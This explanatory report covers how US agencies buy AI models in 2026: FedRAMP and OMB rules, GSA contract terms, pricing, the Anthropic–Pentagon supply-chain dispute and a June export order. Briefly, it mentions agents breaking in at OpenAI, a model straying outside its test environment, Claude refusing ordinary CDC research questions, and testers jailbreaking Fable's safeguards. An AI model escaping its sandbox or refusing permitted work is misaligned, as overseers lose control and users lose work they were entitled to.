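Even with an expedited process, the review of ChatGPT took about seven months. It began in September 2025, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. OpenAI (2026) announced Moderate approval on 27 April for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, which lets other programs use its models. A long government shutdown had delayed the start of the Moderate pilot, so the same review might take less time now.

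After FedRAMP approves a service, each agency still has to authorize its own use of it. A senior official, called the authorizing official, reads the FedRAMP file and considers what the agency will add, such as the data staff will enter and the internal systems the model will connect to. If the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, he or she signs an authorization to operate. Agencies can reuse the FedRAMP file instead of repeating the whole review, but how long authorization takes varies with the agency and the use. FedRAMP's marketplace now shows the two steps separately, calling an approved service "certified" and counting the authorization letters that agencies have signed. It also sorts services into classes A to D, where C corresponds to Moderate.

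FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. The Department of War rates clouds on its own Impact Levels, using 4 and 5 for sensitive unclassified data and 6 for data up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews the cloud, and an authorizing official then approves the particular system that will use it. Intelligence agencies approve systems for their own Top Secret networks. At these levels, reviewers also check whether the cloud is cut off from public networks and whether its operators hold security clearances.

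Some Claude models on Amazon's government cloud have approval for Levels 4 and 5 (MeriTalk, *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*). Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in September that Mythos would also be available "on the high side", meaning on classified networks (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*).

### The rules on buying

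Two memoranda that OMB issued on 3 April 2025 set the general rules for civilian agencies. The White House (2025) presented them as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". According to the National Law Review, M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, requires them to publish a yearly inventory of their uses and to provide human oversight and appeals where AI has a "high impact". AI counts as high-impact when its output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects, such as cutting off someone's benefits. An agent that changes the controls of a power grid by itself would probably qualify, while a model that lists possible flaws for engineers to check probably would not.

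OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), governs how agencies buy AI. It tells them to test competing products where practicable and to keep testing after purchase with data the vendor can't see. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent, and must protect the agency from becoming too dependent on one vendor to switch. The memorandum also encourages agencies to reserve the right to return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse. It applies to contracts that agencies opened for offers from 30 September 2025 onward. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (The Legal 500, 2026), a legal commentary dated 28 October 2026, still treated it as current policy.

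M-25-22 exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and most purchases for research, so it applied to CISA but not the NSA. This may be part of the reason the NSA got Mythos first, although the laws on securing government systems applied to both agencies.

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, added a requirement about content. Language models that agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's guidance on the order, M-26-04, by Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to ask each vendor for four things:

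- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way to report outputs that break the principles

Under M-26-04, agencies should avoid asking for model weights. They should make its requirements conditions of payment in their contracts, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. A Department of Energy (2026) letter dated 8 May applied the guidance to that department's purchasing. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

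Neutrality is rarely an issue for a model used to find software flaws. M-26-04 notes that truthfulness matters more than neutrality in a tool that summarises security incidents. Anthropic had also published a long system card for Mythos Preview, so the paperwork would not have been much of an obstacle.

### GSA's contract clause

The newest rule, a GSA contract clause on protecting government data in language models, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. After industry objected, GSA narrowed the clause in June and dropped a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The final version covers purchases in which a language model is a material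 feature of the product and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own regulations that works as policy without formal rulemaking. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Contracting officers must use the clause in new solicitations and may add it to existing contracts if they give the contractor something in return. GSA will change its catalogue contracts through later mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, so an agency ordering from the catalogue in December should check whether its contract has the clause yet. Contracts that agencies sign outside GSA don't get the clause automatically.

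The clause limits government data to premises both sides have agreed on or to FedRAMP-authorized services, unless the contracting officer consents to another arrangement. The vendor must delete the data when the contract ends and give 30 days' notice before replacing a model. It has five business days to pass on news that a developer is retiring one. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* also reports that the government may suspend use at any time and that contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. Each time Anthropic loosened Fable's filters, a vendor selling the model under the clause would have had to decide whether the change was material.

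These terms override the vendor's own commercial terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes. This helps small agencies, which could rarely negotiate such terms alone. The final clause is weaker on ideology. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, while M-26-04 still directs agencies to put both of its principles into their contracts. An agency that relies on GSA's wording alone may fall short of OMB's guidance.

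### One price for the whole government

GSA keeps a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, and in August 2025 it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Through OneGov, it also negotiates special prices for all agencies at once. GSA announced in August 2025 that Anthropic would offer Claude for $1 per agency for up to a year, including new frontier models as the company released them. OpenAI made a similar offer.

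OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced their low flat prices for agencies with billing by the token. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported OpenAI's change in September 2026, and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* reported Anthropic's in October. Google kept its low flat price, as FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported in November.

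| Product | First offer | Terms in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until 31 December 2028 | FedScoop |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage, no end date announced | MeriTalk |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until 28 February 2027 | FedScoop |

Suppose a security team's agents read 10 billion tokens in a year and write 500 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model of the summer, had a list price of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so this work would cost $65,000, or $32,500 after the discount. At the April list price of Mythos Preview, the same work would cost $312,500. GSA's Claude discount covers "eligible" models, and it isn't clear whether Mythos is one of them.

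Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare, argued for OneGov in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, saying that fifty agencies negotiating separately for the same software get worse prices than one buyer. GSA says the initiative has saved more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it on AI. If GSA calculated that figure by comparing the deals with list prices, it includes money that agencies would never have spent.

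Nearly free offers are bad for competition because no smaller company can undercut $1. They also weaken an agency's bargaining position once its staff have built their work around one product. Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said in August that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. She also said some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts, so a central price can serve as a ceiling in other talks. The newer terms have no minimum purchase, which makes leaving easier, but they shift the risk of heavy use to the agency. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

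An agency may skip competition even when there is a common price list. In October the Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to award Anthropic a contract for Claude models without seeking other offers, according to Nextgov reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026).

### Other ways to get a model

**Cloud companies and resellers.** An agency that already buys from Amazon or Google can often add a model to its existing cloud contract, and OpenAI also sells through a reseller, Carahsoft. This is usually the quickest way to get a public model, and it lets an agency compare several developers' models in one place. But the agency has less influence over the developer, because the company it pays can't change the model or the developer's rules. M-26-04 acknowledges that a reseller can supply only as much information as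 the developer will share. GSA's clause makes the seller responsible even for a model it doesn't control.

**Prototype agreements.** Congress lets the Department of War and some other agencies pay for prototypes through "other transactions", which are exempt from most procurement rules. In June 2025 the department gave OpenAI one of these agreements, worth up to $200 million. The agency can negotiate almost every term, including access to models that aren't on sale, so it has more bargaining power than a customer buying a listed product. Later competition suffers because, if companies competed for the prototype and it succeeds, the agency may give the winner a production contract without holding another competition.

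A federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory contributes staff and facilities but no money, and the company may contribute a model. Because the agreement isn't a purchase, companies don't compete on price. This arrangement suits a laboratory that wants to study what a model can do, but not an agency that wants to use a model to search its payment system every week. M-25-22's research exemption also doesn't cover an agency that is developing a particular application for itself.

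**Free places in a developer's programme.** Project Glasswing came with free credits, which appeal to an agency with no budget for access. Federal law generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, partly to stop suppliers from demanding payment afterwards. Agencies usually deal with this by having the supplier sign a statement that it expects no payment. The agency has almost no bargaining power because the developer decides who gets in, what they may do and when the credits end. A free trial also gives the developer an advantage over rivals when the agency later has money to spend.

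A free service needs an authorization to operate just as a paid one does, because an agency that sends it source code takes the same security risk.

### How GPT-5.6 reached federal agencies

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to government use in under six weeks. Washenko (2026) reported the restriction on 25 June 2026 in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, and the preview began the next day. It included about 20 partners, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The Commerce Department cleared a wide release after more testing by CAISI, during which OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that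 agencies could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | ChatGPT Enterprise has FedRAMP Moderate approval | Before it | OpenAI |
| 26 June | Limited preview | 0 | Stan |
| 8 July | Report that Commerce has cleared the model | 12 | Stan |
| 9 July | Public release | 13 | Outlook Business |
| 4 August | Report that agencies can use it | 39 | Kelley |

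The government's review took up most of the first 13 days and delayed access for both the public and agencies. Only agencies had to wait the next 26 days. Neither a new FedRAMP review nor a price negotiation explains this second wait, because ChatGPT Enterprise was already approved and the $1 deal ran until the end of September. OpenAI says it adds features to its government service through FedRAMP's Significant Change Notification process, in which a company reports changes to an approved service. Preparing the model for the separate government environment and reporting the change could account for some of the delay. OpenAI was also dealing with the July break-in by its own agents, which may have made everyone more cautious. The available reports don't establish the cause, and Kelley's date shows only that the model was available by then.

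Government customers don't seem to need to wait a month after a model's public release. Amazon had Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in its government cloud on release day, and Anthropic had it on its own government service about a week later.

The longest step was the seven-month review of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI had finished before GPT-5.6 appeared. A developer without an approved service would first have had to wait for a similar review, or sell through a cloud company that had already been through one. Agencies without their own authorization for ChatGPT still had to complete one after 4 August. Defence staff had a separate route. In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that the Pentagon's AI platform would soon carry ChatGPT.

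### Why restricted models fit badly

GPT-5.6 became easy to buy once it was an ordinary product with a public price, sold through a service that agencies already used. A restricted model lacks most of these advantages.

The buying rules are written for products that agencies can compare before buying. Under M-25-22, agencies should do market research, see demonstrations in realistic conditions and test competing offers. In April 2026 an agency could not have tested Mythos Preview against a rival, because it needed Anthropic's permission to try the model and no similar product was on sale. Agencies may buy without competition when only one supplier can meet a need, which was easy to argue for Mythos Preview. The argument is weaker in December, because OpenAI also sells restricted cyber models. But a fair comparison would require both developers to vet and admit the agency before it chose either,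 and each could refuse. An agency with access to one restricted model can still use its own code to compare that model with public ones.

Developers also update models faster than the government approves them. Anthropic went through four versions of Mythos between April and November, about as long as FedRAMP's review of ChatGPT took. An approval tied to one version would have been out of date almost as soon as it was granted, so it makes sense to approve the service and let the developer update the models inside it. But two models can be equally safe with an agency's data and behave very differently on its network. Mythos 5, for example, strayed outside its test environment far more often than Mythos 5.2. An authorizing official who approved the service without examining the model would have missed that difference. For models that act as agents, the agency should repeat its own tests whenever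 the version changes, even if FedRAMP requires nothing new.

The right to return to an older version, which M-25-22 encourages, may be unwise here because the older Mythos was more likely to stray from its task. GSA's 30 days' notice helps with planned replacements, but it would not have helped with the sudden shutdown that followed the June export order.

Agencies that get access through a partner programme may have no contract. Without one, they lack GSA's terms on notice, deletion and data, and the developer can rearrange the programme, as Anthropic did with Glasswing in October. An agency can reduce these risks by getting the main terms in writing before anyone uploads code, including how much notice the developer will give before ending access.

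Mythos 5.2, a restricted model, became available through an ordinary purchasing channel in November, when it launched in Amazon's government cloud. That cloud has FedRAMP High approval, but an agency should confirm that the approval covers Mythos, and the agency's own official still has to sign the authorization.

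## Disputes over permitted uses

A contract for a model also has to settle what the agency may do with it. Developers expect customers to accept usage policies that prohibit certain uses. A government agency already answers to the law, the courts and Congress, and may not want to answer to a supplier as well. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War could not agree on two such limits, so the department excluded the company from its supply chain.

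### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

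Anthropic gave these customers a looser usage policy than its commercial one, which let them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the policy never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. The department worked under those two limits for about two years and recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supplier.

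In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so Michael could no longer accept Anthropic's two limits without departing from a written order.

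Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. On 26 February Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

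The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days the General Services Administration, the Treasury, the State Department and others had cut off Claude. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

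Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

The department's best argument is about accountability. Elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, and voters, courts and Congress can hold them responsible, but voters cannot remove a supplier. If every company added its own limits to those in the law, commanders would have to know the policies of each firm whose software they relied on, and any firm could change its policy in the middle of a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), warning of the "operational uncertainty"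 that arises when a mission-critical vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

The department also objected that vague limits are unworkable. There is no agreed number of people at which surveillance becomes "mass", and a ship's gun that fires at incoming aircraft faster than a sailor could react might or might not count as autonomous. Someone has to decide such cases, and Michael told the court that in a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described this as an offer to permit exceptions. Even so, a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and the proposal is the best evidence for Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto.

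Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company knew its models' failures better than a customer could. On this view, Anthropic was stating a limit of its product, much as an aircraft maker states a maximum load, without claiming command over the military.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance was a legal one, with Amodei writing that AI changes what is possible in ways "existing law was not written to address". In the past, even a lawful programme could watch only as many people as its analysts could handle. A model that can read everything removes that limit, so a promise to obey the law may now permit surveillance that legislators never considered. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which also counts against the charge that it sought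 a veto.

The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, and it justifies only a temporary limit, because models improve. A more reliable model would make mass surveillance worse. Anthropic's surveillance limit therefore rests on a view of what the law ought to be, and the department could fairly ask why a company should enforce that view. But the department's alternative leaves officials to interpret the law themselves in programmes that outsiders can't see. Congress could settle this better than either side by writing a rule on AI surveillance.

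### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product.

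On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252, but left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

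#### The August ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and lacked the reason to expect sabotage that section 3252 requires. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also conducting the negotiations. He dated it 2 March, after the president and Hegseth had announced the outcome.

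Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could do neither. A model doesn't change once it is installed on the department's systems, and Anthropic can't access it or read the prompts. To replace it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

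The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. They conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so their case against Anthropic in particular came down to a loss of trust. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was meanwhile discussing Mythos with the company for sensitive work. (The department's own NSA was already using it.)

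#### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile purpose, but held that the act doesn't require one and that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates what Claude does by training it to refuse some tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company acts with "noble intentions" while calling the manipulation itself a "certainty".

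The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two incidents helped persuade the judges: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would breach its terms.

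Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a defence software company, and Amodei then told the department that Anthropic had no objection. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, a much easier test for the government to pass than whether Claude was likely to fail in combat.

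The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Officials had kept negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit took this as a sign that the department cared about the contract and not the criticism, while Lin thought it suggested that officials didn't really believe Anthropic was dangerous. Lin also relied on the punishment coming the day after Amodei's statement, but that is weak evidence because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before the statement. Hegseth's announcement is better evidence, because it presented the designation as a response to Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The order to every agency, including those that have nothing to do with weapons, is also hard to explain as a contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the department's narrower designation, which is easier to explain that way.

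Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "or otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. The majority could answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Her reading still seems better, because the majority's has no obvious limit. National Law Review points out that a company able to cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a supply-chain risk.

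The 2018 act also requires the government to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued that the department could simply not buy the model. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system. The department's best answer to Dunbar is that even if it stopped buying Claude, it could still receive it inside another contractor's product. Its lawyers made this argument in California, but Lin noted that it did not appear in Michael's memorandum.

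### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that he expected the court to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive, but three cases are too few to justify much confidence in his prediction.

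The table shows the situation in late November, the latest date covered by public reports. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two rulings fit together.

| Government action | Position in late November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | Blocked | Mondaq |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked; the government concedes it had no legal basis | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
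| Designation under section 3252 | Struck down in August | Mondaq |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Upheld in September; rehearing request pending | Morse |

Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude, and several do. The Department of War may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs it to in writing. The scope of the ban is unclear, however. It covers products used "as part of the performance" of a contract, and National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the question.

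### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January order required every AI contract to allow any lawful use, so other developers faced the same clause. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff. In May the press reported agreements to put other developers' models on classified networks. These agreements were also subject to the order.

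Other companies accepted the clause in these deals, which supports the department's view that its demand was ordinary. The deals don't show that any model is reliable enough to run a weapon. A developer that signs leaves that judgement to the department, which tests models before use but has its own reasons to want them in service. The deals also don't resolve Anthropic's concern about surveillance, because a contract that allows whatever the law allows has the same gaps as the law.

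The agreements also weaken the argument that Anthropic held a veto. The department could get similar work from several suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal caused delays and extra expense but didn't stop the department from doing anything.

Accepting the clause may protect developers less than they think. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, training a model to refuse something counts as manipulating it, and adding a safety layer that blocks requests would seem to count too. The government's lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance regardless of the contract. She took this to mean that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by accepting the department's terms. The department could raise the same suspicion about any developer it no longer trusted.

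### What each kind of term can do

The two sides argued about a usage policy, which is only one way to limit what a customer does. A developer can also build refusals and filters into the product, reserve the right to suspend service, or ask for audit rights. Each of these methods works differently on a classified network than on the developer's own servers.

| Term | What the developer can do | What the agency can do | Who could tell if someone broke it |
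|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Object, sue or decline to renew, if it learns of a breach | Anything the model will do, until someone objects | On a classified network, usually only the agency |
| Technical safeguard | Block a request without seeing it | Test for refusals, or ask for a version without them | The user sees a refusal, but may miss a quietly weaker answer |
| Right to suspend service | Cut off access on its own servers | Negotiate a notice period and keep a second supplier ready | Both sides, at once |
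| Audit right | Have someone check the records of use | Decide who is cleared to see them | The auditor, if the records are complete |

Anthropic's two limits were the weakest kind because it had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems and couldn't see how the department used Claude. It would probably have learned of a violation, such as mass surveillance, only from a whistleblower or a journalist. The department still went to great lengths to remove the limits. They mattered because military lawyers read contracts and a written ban gives a reluctant official grounds to refuse an order.

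A right to suspend service would have given Anthropic no more control over its models on the department's isolated networks, where it could only refuse to supply the next version. An agency that uses a restricted model on the developer's own servers has more reason to worry about a veto than the department had with Claude Gov.

Technical safeguards work on any network, but they can't tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. A model asked to find patterns in a million phone records receives the same request whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American voters. Training the model to refuse such requests would also block legitimate analysts, but without that training, no technical safeguard enforces the limit.

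An audit right might have served both sides better. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, though Anthropic can't see the scores. The department's inspector general, or another cleared reviewer outside the chain of command, could sample the high-scoring prompts each quarter and tell both parties whether any use had breached an agreed limit. Commanders wouldn't need to call a company in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic would have some assurance that its limits were being followed. But a reviewer inside the government may be reluctant to report a breach, and the parties would still have to define "mass surveillance" precisely enough for the reviewer to recognise it.

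### Lessons for agencies

An agency can lose access to a model because of a dispute it has no part in. The Treasury was not involved in the dispute over weapons, yet it removed Claude in the first week of March, and by April it was trying to get Mythos, another Anthropic model. The dispute also led one contractor, an Anthropic partner, to replace Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. This is another reason to keep a second model ready, though a restricted model may have no good substitute.

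The parties should settle disputed uses before the agency builds anything around a model. It helps to list real tasks and have the developer answer yes or no to each, because people can agree on "no mass surveillance" and still disagree about a particular database. The agency should then run its own prompts through the exact version it will receive. This test would have shown the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that its commercial model refused some researchers' questions. The contract should grant likely exceptions in advance.

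### Lessons for developers

Anthropic stated its limits openly, enforced them in good faith and offered to leave, but it still lost in the D.C. Circuit. If that ruling stands, developers can't count on good motives to protect them. Seventeen former national security officials told the full court that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the department dislikes can bring a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The effect will probably be narrower, with developers keeping safeguards on their public models but no longer writing limits into defence contracts, where the limits would matter most.

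The ruling poses a particular problem for restricted models. Mythos Preview's cybersecurity-only terms were far narrower than Claude Gov's. Under the majority's reading, an official could describe that restriction, or the power to close an account, as a supply-chain risk. The official would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the D.C. Circuit judges were lenient on both requirements.

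A developer has some protection when the government badly wants its model. The government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos throughout the lawsuits, and Lin cited those talks as evidence that officials didn't regard the company as a saboteur. But the department kept the designation in force, and its lawyers were still defending it in November.

A developer that wants to limit how an agency uses its model would do better to agree on a few precise restrictions before deployment than to rely on a broad policy and a promise to consider exceptions. Anthropic came close to this when it gave up all its restrictions except two prohibitions. Its offer to decide exceptions case by case hurt its position most, because it let the department present a product restriction as a demand for a say in command decisions.

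## When government decides who else may use a model

While Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what the government could do with a model it had bought, the administration began to influence which other customers could have one. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, but officials knew what the strongest models could do before most people did, because developers briefed them and let them run tests. Officials could also use older legal powers if a developer ignored their concerns.

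In late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations to Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and computing power as the reasons. Officials reportedly feared that serving the newcomers would hinder the government's use of the model, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An agency that depends on a model with limited capacity benefits if fewer others use it, even if the risk from hackers is small. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, though it isn't clear whether the White House had changed its mind.

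### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, after US government testers had spent part of the previous weeks attacking Fable's safeguards. After a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Friday 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including its own employees and people inside the United States. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in a Californian office as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

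The order took effect at once. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it had to switch off both models for everyone. Its older models kept running.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argues that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

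David Sacks, the president's adviser on technology, said the administration had acted "reluctantly" because Dario Amodei would not resolve the problem, and that Anthropic had put its consumer model ahead of safety. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that Amodei had argued his case to officials in three phone calls.

A jailbreak could justify an order on Fable 5, whose filters keep the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but it doesn't explain the order on Mythos 5, which vetted organisations already used without those filters. Concern about China may also have played a part. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South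 Korean telecommunications provider.

### A letter to one company

Export rules usually rely on published lists, which any company can check before selling abroad. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis to the concern about foreign intelligence, but it knew of no precedent for using that regulation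 to control access by every foreigner.

The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, which was new. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud, without receiving its technology or source code, was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, which gave a court less reason to settle the question.

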